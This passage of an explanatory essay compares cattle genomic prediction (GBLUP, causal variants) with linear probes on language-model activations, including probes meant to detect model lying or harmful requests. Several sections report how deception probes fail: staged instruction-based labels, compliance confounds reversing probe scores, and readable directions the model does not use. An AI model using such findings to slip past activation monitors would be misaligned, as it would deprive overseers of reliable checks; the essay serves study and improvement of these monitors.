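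A gene editor, however, can't use a stand-in and has to change the K232A position itself.

Knowing the variant also helps a breeder judge which combinations of traits are possible. Suppose a stretch of DNA raises fat content and lowers milk volume. If two neighboring variants are responsible, recombination will eventually produce a chromosome with the good version of each, and the breeder can select for it. If a single variant does both, recombination cannot separate the two effects. GBLUP can predict both traits accurately in either case without showing which is true. K232A is a single variant that affects both traits, so a breeder who wants the higher-fat milk of the lysine version has to make up the lost volume with other genes.

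Breeders also need the variant, or a very reliable marker for it, when a single error does serious harm. Errors in individual marker effects matter less in a ranking, because thousands of them partly cancel out. But if two parents carry the same lethal defect without showing it, a quarter of their offspring on average will inherit two copies and die. Devailly, Eynard and colleagues (2025), in *The future of systems genetics in farm animal sciences*, cite a case from Manech Tête Rousse dairy sheep. Researchers linked the deaths of fetuses and newborn lambs to the duplication of a single DNA letter in the gene SLC33A1, so breeders can identify carriers by testing for that duplication.

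Hornless cattle show how a marker could mislead in such a test. Ben Zaabza and colleagues describe two variants on chromosome 1, either of which prevents horns from growing. The Celtic variant replaces a short piece of DNA, while the Friesian variant duplicates about 80,000 letters of DNA. A marker that animals inherit along with the Celtic variant could fail to detect a bull that is hornless because of the Friesian variant. Testing for both variants directly avoids this problem.

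A strong association is not enough to identify such variants. Neighboring variants are inherited together, so the one most strongly associated with a trait is often not the cause, as *Integrative analysis of GWAS, Bayesian fine-mapping, Mendelian randomization and colocalization* points out. Geneticists therefore use fine-mapping, which estimates the probability that each variant in a region is the causal one. *Sequence-based GWAS in 180,000 German Holstein cattle reveals new candidate variants* applies fine-mapping to milk traits and lists plausible causal variants for each signal. The estimated probabilities still come from associations and depend on the model's assumptions. Ben Zaabza and colleagues list eight requirements that geneticists have proposed for calling a variant causal, including comparisons between species, an understanding of the gene's function, and an experiment that alters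 the site.

The mechanism of even a well-established variant can be unsettled. Geneticists identified K232A in the early 2000s and attributed its effect to the altered enzyme. Alemu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Fink and colleagues found that the same DNA change also affects how cells splice the gene's RNA. Someone who uses gene editing to make that DNA change gets both effects and doesn't need to know how much each contributes to the fat in the milk. If a chemist wanted to make milk richer with a feed additive that speeds up the enzyme, they would need to know.

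## How closely does a linear probe resemble a genomic prediction?

A breeder can rank cows by milk fat without knowing how the DGAT1 gene works. Similarly, researchers who fit linear probes want to detect, for example, that a language model is lying without knowing how the network produces the lie. A probe fitted by ridge regression has the same formula as GBLUP, so conclusions about GBLUP that follow from the algebra alone also apply to the probe. Conclusions that depend on how cattle inherit DNA or how farmers record milk need to be checked separately for probes.

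### Building a probe

Google DeepMind has used probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the basic recipe. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. To build a probe, a researcher takes five steps:

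1. Choose a layer. Kramár and colleagues took one from the middle of the network. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, who wanted to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm, used cross-validation and settled on layer 31 of 80.
2. Run texts with known labels through the network and save the activations of every token at that layer.
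3. Pool the tokens, so that each text has one list of numbers. The simplest way is to average them. McKenzie and colleagues also tried using only the last token, which worked poorly, probably because the signs of high stakes can be anywhere in a conversation.
4. Fit the weights. The score is s = w·x + b, where x is the pooled list, w the weights and b a constant. For yes-or-no labels, researchers usually choose w and b by logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and penalizes confident mistakes most. For numerical labels, such as a year of birth, they often use ridge regression.
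5. Set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

The network computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe uses about a millionth of the compute needed to have another language model read each conversation.

Breeders can skip the last step because they only need to rank the candidates. *A Ranking Approach to Genomic Selection* (Blondel, Onogi and colleagues, 2015) therefore suggests judging genomic predictions by their rankings. One of its measures is the share of pairs a predictor puts in the right order. For yes-or-no labels, this share equals the AUROC, the usual measure for probes. An AUROC of 1 means every positive text scores above every negative one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the order is completely reversed.

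A probe that ranks conversations well can still miss many high-stakes ones when few false alarms are allowed. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones.

### The same equation

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted ridge probes to the Llama 2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events. With the activations in a matrix A and the labels in Y, their weights are

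Ŵ = (A′A + λI)⁻¹ A′Y

This is the formula for GBLUP's marker effects, with activations in place of marker counts. A probe's prediction for a text can therefore be calculated from the labels of texts with similar activations, just as GBLUP can predict an animal's breeding value from the records of genetically similar animals.

A new text's score is a weighted sum of the training labels. Each label's weight depends on the similarities between texts, which are now sums of products of activations. Blondel and colleagues note that machine learning researchers call the general version of this method kernel ridge regression, while breeders call it RKHS regression.

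Breeders can calculate λ from variances, but probe researchers generally try a range of values and keep the one that best predicts texts left out of the fit. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), for example, tried twenty values from 0.01 to 1,000.

Probe researchers also often have more data than breeders do for each weight they estimate. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for birth year to 4,096 activations using 8,000 prompts about named people. With more texts than activations, least squares has a single solution, so the records no longer leave the weights undetermined. The weights can still be very unreliable, though. Emneby and colleagues show this by describing the activations in terms of their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation. The weight on each direction is

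weight = (covariance with the label) / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of texts. With λ = 10,000 and 8,000 texts, λ/n is 1.25. A direction with a variance of 100 keeps 99% of its least-squares weight, while one with a variance of 0.01 keeps less than 1%. Without the penalty, a small chance covariance in a direction that hardly varies can produce an enormous weight.

The same formula applies to GBLUP and helps explain why GBLUP uses family information so well. Among the Australian sheep, the largest principal components described breeds, strains and families, and the penalty shrinks these directions least. The largest directions among texts may similarly reflect language, format or topic.

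Markers and activations correspond less closely. A marker is a particular place on a chromosome, but a single activation often has no meaning of its own. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Rotating the axes of this space and adjusting the network to match would leave the network's computation unchanged. A feature such as "this text is in French" may therefore be a direction that combines thousands of activations. The rotation does not change the similarities between texts, however, so a ridge probe gives the same scores with or without it.

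### Lying about money

The three-marker example carries over if each code describes a feature of a text:

- Feature 1 is the topic, with 1 for money and −1 for the weather.
- Feature 2 is 1 if the model is lying and −1 if it is honest.
- Feature 3 is the language, with 1 for English and −1 for French.

Training text A is a lie about money in English, with the codes (1, 1, 1) and the label 1. Text B is an honest English text about the weather, with the codes (−1, −1, 1) and the label −1. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.4 for topic, 0.4 for lying and 0 for language.

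A French lie about money then scores 0.8, the same as text A. But an honest English text about money scores 0, and so does an English lie about the weather. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would miss the lie about the weather. It would still look perfect in cross-validation on a larger dataset of the same kind, in which every lie was about money.

A cattle breeder in the same position has to wait until recombination separates the two markers, but a probe researcher can write the missing texts. If she adds the honest text about money and the lie about the weather to the training set, correctly labelled, the weights become 0 for topic, 0.8 for lying and 0 for language.

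*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work on probes trained only on affirmative statements. The direction these probes found mixed truth with a second direction that depended on whether a statement was affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training set separated the two. To fix a probe this way, the researcher has to suspect which feature is mixed in with the target.

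### What logistic regression changes

Most probes for lying use logistic regression, for which the ridge formula does not hold. However, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) prove in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that if the fit includes a penalty on the probe's squared weights, the score is still a sum of similarities to the training texts, each multiplied by a coefficient. A text's coefficient depends on how much a change in its score would change the error being minimized.

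With ridge regression, each text's weight is proportional to its label minus its fitted score, as it was for bulls. With logistic regression, the weight is proportional to the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. A lie that the probe rates as 99% likely to be a lie gets a weight proportional to 0.01, while one rated at 50% gets fifty times as much, so difficult texts have most of the influence. Ridge regression treats obvious lies less sensibly. A lie with a label of 1 and a fitted score of 1.5 gets a negative weight, which pulls down the scores of similar lies.

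The probabilities depend on the weights, so a computer has to find both by repeated approximation. The result also holds only if the computer gets very close to the best fit. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for a fixed 1,000 passes through the data and used a different kind of penalty, so the sum may not be exact for their probes.

The similarity form is useful because it shows which training examples contributed most to a score. Yeh and colleagues examined an image network that had labeled an antelope as a deer. The training examples that counted most against "antelope" included many pictures of antelopes alongside other animals, which people had labeled as the other animal.

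Fitting a probe with logistic regression is still close to what breeders do, because they face the same choice of method when a trait comes in categories, such as how calmly a cow behaves during milking. They can treat the categories as ordinary numbers, or use a threshold model, which assumes a hidden continuous scale with cut-off points. In *Optimized Animal Models for the Genetic Evaluation of Conformation Traits* (2026), a study of Gir dairy cattle, the two methods ranked bulls almost identically, with correlations above 0.94. However, *Reduction in accuracy of genomic prediction for ordered categorical data* found the threshold model more accurate.

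### Correlated features and near-duplicate texts

Linkage disequilibrium has a counterpart in text, where some features tend to occur together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out that in natural text, truth is confounded with style, topic and how often a claim appears. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the intended concept.

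Associations can also come from the way researchers make their data. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words. They changed the procedure and removed texts that could be classified simply by counting giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

Recombination weakens the associations between markers and variants at a predictable rate. The association between topic and lying in the texts follows no such rule, and it can disappear or reverse as soon as someone uses the probe on texts from another source.

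For a probe, the counterpart of relatives is texts that share a template, a subject or much of their wording. A probe can score a test text correctly because the training set contains near-copies of it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, correct for one version of this problem with a control task. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the label only by memorizing words. They subtract the score on this task from the score on the real one. The simulation with markers on the wrong chromosomes had a similar purpose, since it showed how accurate GBLUP could be from family membership alone.

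Places in the same part of a city can also act like relatives. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places in New York City. The probe for Llama-2-7B explained 22% of the variance in location. Scores this low can't show whether the model represents the city's geography or the probe merely picks up cues in the wording. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole boroughs, their probes did only slightly better than chance.

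### Activations depend on context and can be changed

A calf's genotype is fixed at conception, so the chip gives the same result wherever the calf lives. By contrast, a network recomputes a sentence's activations each time it processes the sentence, and they depend on the preceding text. Activations also depend on the network, so in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained separate probes for every model they tested, including modified versions of the same original model.

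Researchers can intervene on activations in a way that breeders can't on living cows. Emneby and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the name of someone born in, say, the 1920s, followed by the start of a sentence about the person's year of birth. While the network processed the name, they replaced the component of its activations along the probe's direction with the one from someone born in the 1980s, and left everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged. If the network uses this direction for birth year, the decade it predicts should move towards the 1980s.

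With no intervention, the mean squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's decade was 13.7. Swapping along a ridge probe's direction, with λ chosen to give the best result in this test, reduced the error to 7.1. Swapping along a least-squares probe's direction left it at 13.7, so the network need not use a probe's direction.

To run the equivalent experiment, a breeder would have to edit embryos and wait years for milk records. Breeders can use the random inheritance of genes as a substitute, but researchers who study probes would have to assign features to texts at random themselves.

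### Staged labels

A milk record is the measured weight of a cow's milk. Gurnee and Tegmark's labels are as reliable, since anyone can check a city's latitude. Breeders also use labels that involve human judgment, such as temperament scores, but these come from someone who has watched the cow being milked.

Labels such as "deceptive" often come from a staged situation. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data for deception probes are pairs in which the same statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, so the label records the instruction. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* used responses that said nothing true or false about the matter in question, so none was a lie. Probes could still be used to identify which instruction the model had received.

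von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested how much this matters. They had three language models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave them 8,916 responses. At first they scored each response after the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone was enough to identify the false answers. They then placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt.

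A separate compliance test paired a correct answer that broke a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that followed it. For example, when the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two possible answers were 13 in round brackets and 11 in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC above 0.5 means that the probe tended to give true answers higher truthfulness scores than false ones.

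| How researchers made the probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the model to be honest or dishonest before the same true facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Told the model to be honest or deceptive, then asked whether it had lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Wrote scenes in which a character has a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
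| Paired an honest and a dishonest reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Used true and false statements of fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Added questions that the model had to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes, whose labels came from instructions, fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The source of the labels can't fully explain the drop, because another probe trained on honest and untruthful instructions fell only from 0.921 to 0.824. The compliance test reversed the scores of all five earlier probes in the table. In their training data, true answers had mostly complied with the model's instructions or its usual training in honesty, so compliance was a confound, as topic was in the example about money.

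The last row is the probe that von Klinski and colleagues built. They added training questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and included both the true and the false reply to each. This supplied the missing examples of true answers that disobey the instruction. As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, the probe's perfect score on the compliance test is not very surprising, since they had removed the problem that test measures. The improvement on the characters' answers is better evidence. But there are probably more features like compliance to find. On another model, Gemma 4, the probe based on the question of whether the model lied scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

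Better data would not settle what counts as a lie. For example, a model playing a flat-earther says false things because a user asked it to. Von Klinski and colleagues call this lying if the answer contradicts what the same model consistently says as a normal assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood can mislead a reader regardless of why the model produced it. They accept that such answers are not clear cases of deception.

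Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explores one alternative to instructions, which is to give a model an incentive to deceive and see what it does. Someone then has to judge whether each response was deceptive, and in that study another language model did so. Cooney and colleagues test lie detectors on models trained for the purpose, and they verify what those models believe. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but researchers still arranged the lies.

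### Why a sum should work at all

Breeders have a theory that explains why adding up marker effects should predict what an animal passes on. A breeding value is a sum by definition, and Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive effects typically account for more than half of the genetic variance, and often nearly all of it. They attribute this to how common the different versions of genes are.

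Suppose a variant raises milk yield by the same amount whether a cow has one copy or two, so its effect is not additive. If the variant has a frequency of 5%, only one cow in 400 has two copies. The rest have none or one, and a straight line fits two points perfectly, so about 97% of the variance it causes is additive. *Open problems in human trait genetics* makes the related point that genes can interact extensively inside cells while a linear model still describes a population well. It also warns that geneticists now often take the additive model for granted.

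For networks, the nearest equivalent is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, so that the activations are approximately a sum:

activations ≈ (strength of feature 1) × (direction 1) + (strength of feature 2) × (direction 2) + …

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that all of a network's features are represented as directions in its activations, and the weak version is that some are. The success of many linear probes supports the weak version, as Barez and colleagues note, and so do experiments in which adding a direction to the activations changes a model's behavior. One counterexample to the strong version, listed in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), is a network that represents a token's position in nested layers, like an onion. The survey also cautions that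 evidence that one feature is linear doesn't show that another is, so a good probe for latitude is no reason to expect one for lying.

Even if a feature is stored as a direction, a weighted sum of activations may not recover it cleanly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats storage as a direction and recovery by a weighted sum as separate assumptions. Networks may store far more features than they have activations, in which case the directions can't all be perpendicular, and a probe for one feature also picks up a little of many others.

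In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the design of language models forces some features to be linearly readable. To choose the next token, a model scores each possible token with a weighted sum of the final activations, using the same weights for every text. If such a sum reveals a feature, two texts with the same value of that feature can differ only in ways that don't affect the sum. The information about the feature must therefore lie along the same directions in every text, where a linear probe can find it. They apply the same reasoning to the linear steps that move information between tokens.

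The argument starts from features that a linear step can read, so it doesn't show that lying is one of them. Language models also contain nonlinear steps, which could use information stored in other forms.

Saurez and colleagues tested what happens without the linear output. They trained a small network with a nonlinear final step to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network got about 95% of new problems right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. In some training runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

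## Does a successful probe show what the model is computing?

In the division experiment, a linear probe usually failed on a network that could do the task. The reverse also happens: a probe can read something from a network's activations very accurately although the network makes no use of it. Someone whose probe separates a model's lies from its honest answers might draw any of three conclusions:

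- **The information is readable.** A weighted sum of the activations distinguishes lies from honest answers. The evidence for this is accuracy on new texts, plus a check that the probe isn't succeeding for some other reason.
- **The model uses it.** Changing this part of the activations would change what the model writes. To find out, a researcher has to intervene on the activations while the model runs.
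- **We know how the model computes it.** Someone can name the steps that lead from the prompt to the lie and predict what would happen if one of them changed. This takes many interventions, at different places in the network, whose results all fit one account.

Milk fat is another example of the difference between predicting a trait, identifying a cause and explaining the mechanism. Geneticists can predict the fat content of a cow's milk from chip markers in her DNA, and they know that the K232A variant changes it, but they haven't settled how.

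### Random labels

Accuracy alone doesn't establish even the first claim, because a probe has weights of its own and can learn labels that the network never represented. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label control task to measure this. Hewitt and Liang fitted probes to ELMo, a language network from 2018, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word was. Then they gave every word a random tag, which a probe can only memorize. Selectivity is their term for the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

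| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer of ELMo | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, second layer of ELMo | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The neural network with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it memorized far more of the random tags. The linear probe still got 71% of the random tags right. The control also affects which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy, perhaps only because it makes individual words easier to recognize, while the second gives higher selectivity. A neural-network probe was also tested on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically,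 and it did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

Selectivity corrects only roughly for memorization, because memorization's share of a probe's accuracy varies, just as relatedness's share of GBLUP's accuracy did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble natural language, because a word such as "love" always has the same tag in the task but is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on an untrained network, and accuracy dropped substantially. If memorization depended only on the probe, accuracy should have stayed the same.

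A control is more informative when it still lets the probe use the shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would recover the right answer from a given internal state. A state's position in the text predicts this to some extent, so a probe could do well by inferring the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes did better with the real labels, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

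Passing such a test still supports only the claim that the information is readable. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode which of two things causes the other in a form that a linear probe can read, yet fail to express it in yes-or-no answers.

### Removing what the probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses information by deleting it and observing how the model's behavior changed. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They fitted a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and fitted a new probe to what remained. They repeated this until the new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Because deleting any directions can harm the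 predictions, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
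| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

All the figures except the number of directions are percentages. BERT's word prediction accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. Deleting the directions for part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech. Probes could also read phrase boundaries quite accurately, but deleting them did no harm. The result for grammatical dependency is hard to interpret, because BERT has only 768 activations per word and deleting 738 random directions was nearly as harmful as deleting the directions for dependency.

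Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from deletion. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a property a probe can read may be unimportant for a task.

Phrase boundaries may still matter for a different task. The table's results come from tests in which BERT could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while random deletions lowered it by less than half a point. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. The table therefore shows only that BERT does not use phrase boundaries for one task, from one layer onwards.

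To save time, researchers often delete only the one direction their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why neither a large effect nor a null result can then be trusted. Suppose two activations always equal the label, like two markers with identical genotypes, and the probe happens to use only the first. Deleting the first disables that probe but doesn't remove the information, because a new probe can read the label from the second. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first activation and doesn't change if it uses the second.

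Jiang found this pattern in small networks that tracked, for example, how deeply a sequence of brackets was nested. Deleting the probe's direction from one of them reduced its task accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe still read the depth perfectly. The opposite error occurred in Mamba, a pretrained language model that Jiang had fine-tuned to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Deleting one direction reduced its accuracy by 0.02%, so the information looked irrelevant, but deleting directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, eliminated almost all of its accuracy.

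Refitting the probe after a deletion takes little compute and can catch both errors. But even repeated deletion removes only information that linear probes can find, and the network may still encode the same information nonlinearly.

### Readable early, hard to steer

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed readability and use over the course of training. The study used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. Xun took six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages between step 1,000 and step 143,000, and gave them four kinds of task. Each combination got three measurements:

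1. how well a linear probe read the right answer from the activations;
2. how well the model's own output indicated the right answer;
3. how much the output changed when Xun added the probe's direction to the activations, compared with adding random directions of the same length.

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. The AUROC of the largest model's answers rose from 0.524, little better than chance, to 0.909 at the final stage.

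Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, pushing the activations towards the right answer made the model less likely to give it. The one positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. With Xun's threshold of about two standard deviations, chance alone would produce roughly two detectable effects among 48 combinations.

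Xun concludes that internal representations become readable before they become causal, and that probes are therefore a safer basis for monitoring a model than for steering it. The experiment shows that a probe can read information accurately from a direction that is nearly useless for steering, but it is weaker evidence that the information had no causal role. By the end of training, the largest model's answers tracked the right ones fairly well, so its output must have depended on something related to the right answer, even though pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect. The model probably used the information in another form, as with the least-squares probe for birth years.

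The early readability may not mean much either. The tasks were narrow contrasts in answer format, and a probe might have succeeded even on a network that had learned little beyond which words were in the prompt. Xun also tested only one simple intervention at one place in each network. In the two largest models, every measured effect of adding a direction of standard length was smaller than the typical effect of adding a random one. Repeating the experiment on two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results.

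### Taking a probe's direction apart

A probe's direction may combine features that the network uses with features that merely accompany them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues separated the two kinds in a truth probe fitted to Google's Gemma-2-9B (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, then by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, although chance would have produced between two and three.

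They then told the model to answer deceptively and removed small groups of features. Removing features that were on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the size of the group. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%.

Some of this difference is built into the design, because the answer was already known to be sensitive to the shared features. When the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", regardless of the facts.

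*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces how a probe's score arises inside the network. It adapts attribution graphs, which show which features contributed to a result and through what paths. Researchers normally build such a graph to explain why a model chose its next token. Palit and colleagues built one for the next token and another for a probe's score on the same prompt. They then removed the features that were in only one graph, or those that were in both. The table gives the results for two probes on Gemma-2-2B.

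| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The features behind the probe's score were largely separate from those behind the next word for toxicity, but overlapped more for truth. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truth probe's graph left the probe's score unchanged, so the graph had not captured what produced that score.

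Palit and colleagues infer that knowing and saying depend on separate circuits. This inference goes beyond their test, which covered only the next token. A model that registers an insult in a quotation might produce the same next word as before and still answer differently two sentences later.

The graphs are more convincing as a description of what each probe responds to. The toxicity score depended heavily on two features from the first layer, one active on slurs and strong expletives and the other on insults to someone's intelligence. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion. Important features for the truth probe responded to place names, the style of news reports, and names in academic settings. Many false statements in the training data put a city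 in the wrong country, which would explain why features responded to place names.

### Deriving a probe from a theory

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used a theory of how a network stores information to calculate what a probe's weights should be. According to the theory, a network combines each item with its role, such as "linguist" with "subject of the sentence", and adds up the combinations. Because the roles are included, "2, 7" and "7, 2" give different sums, whereas a plain sum of concepts would be the same for both.

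Suppose the number 2 has the vector (1, 0) and 7 has (0, 1), while first place has (1, 0) and second place has (1, 1). We combine an item with a place by multiplying each entry in the item's vector by each entry in the place's vector, which gives a grid with one row for each entry in the item's vector. For "2, 7", the two grids add up to one with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). To find the item in first place, we multiply the two entries in each row by 1 and −1 respectively and add the products. The first row gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for 2. For "7, 2", the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the same calculation gives (0, 1), the vector for 7.

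This calculation is a weighted sum of the stored numbers, so it is a linear probe. If a network stores sentences this way, one set of item vectors should be enough to construct separate probes for the subject, verb and object.

Zhang and McCoy tested this in three language models and three models that convert sentences into vectors, using sentences in which a person with one of 77 occupations does something to another. They also tested it on small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. The constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones and tended to fail at the same positions. Zhang and McCoy also changed the subject of a sentence inside the language models, calculating the change from the theory instead of copying activations from a second sentence, as is usual. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in all three language models.

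Zhang and McCoy still needed training data, because they fitted the theory's vectors to each network's activations using sentences whose subjects, verbs and objects they knew. But a single fitted description accounts for several probes and for the effects of an intervention. It describes the format in which the network stores a sentence, but doesn't explain how the network puts the sentence into that format or works out an answer from it. The sentences they used all had the same simple structure.

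### An algorithm for every network

To show how a network computes something, researchers look for circuits, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as the smallest parts of a network's computation responsible for a task. In one well-known example, the model should complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Researchers have traced this behavior to components that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one.

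Causal abstraction formally tests such accounts. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that computes an intermediate value, in this case whether the giver is the person named first or second. She runs the network on two texts that differ in this value and copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds it from one run into the other. If the account is right, the network should now produce the other name. She scores the account by the share of swaps that have the predicted result.

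The researcher must first find which part of the activations to copy, usually by fitting a map that rearranges them until the step is separate from everything else. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can take any form, then under fairly mild assumptions a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the task it solves. One assumption is that different texts always produce different activations. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the two texts, compute the algorithm's answer, and return activations that lead the network to that answer. In that case, the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

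This also happened in practice. With flexible maps, the names algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights in 100% of swaps, although an untrained model can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with probes, where more flexible ones could learn labels that the network did not represent.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the experiments, one algorithm for a simpler task never scored much above 50%, even with flexible maps. Researchers can also avoid most of the problem by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends such tests and notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable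 nonlinearly.

But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine a network that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the value along a separate direction, which the network does use, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. A sentence about one man has the values (−3, −1), and a sentence about one woman has (3, −1).

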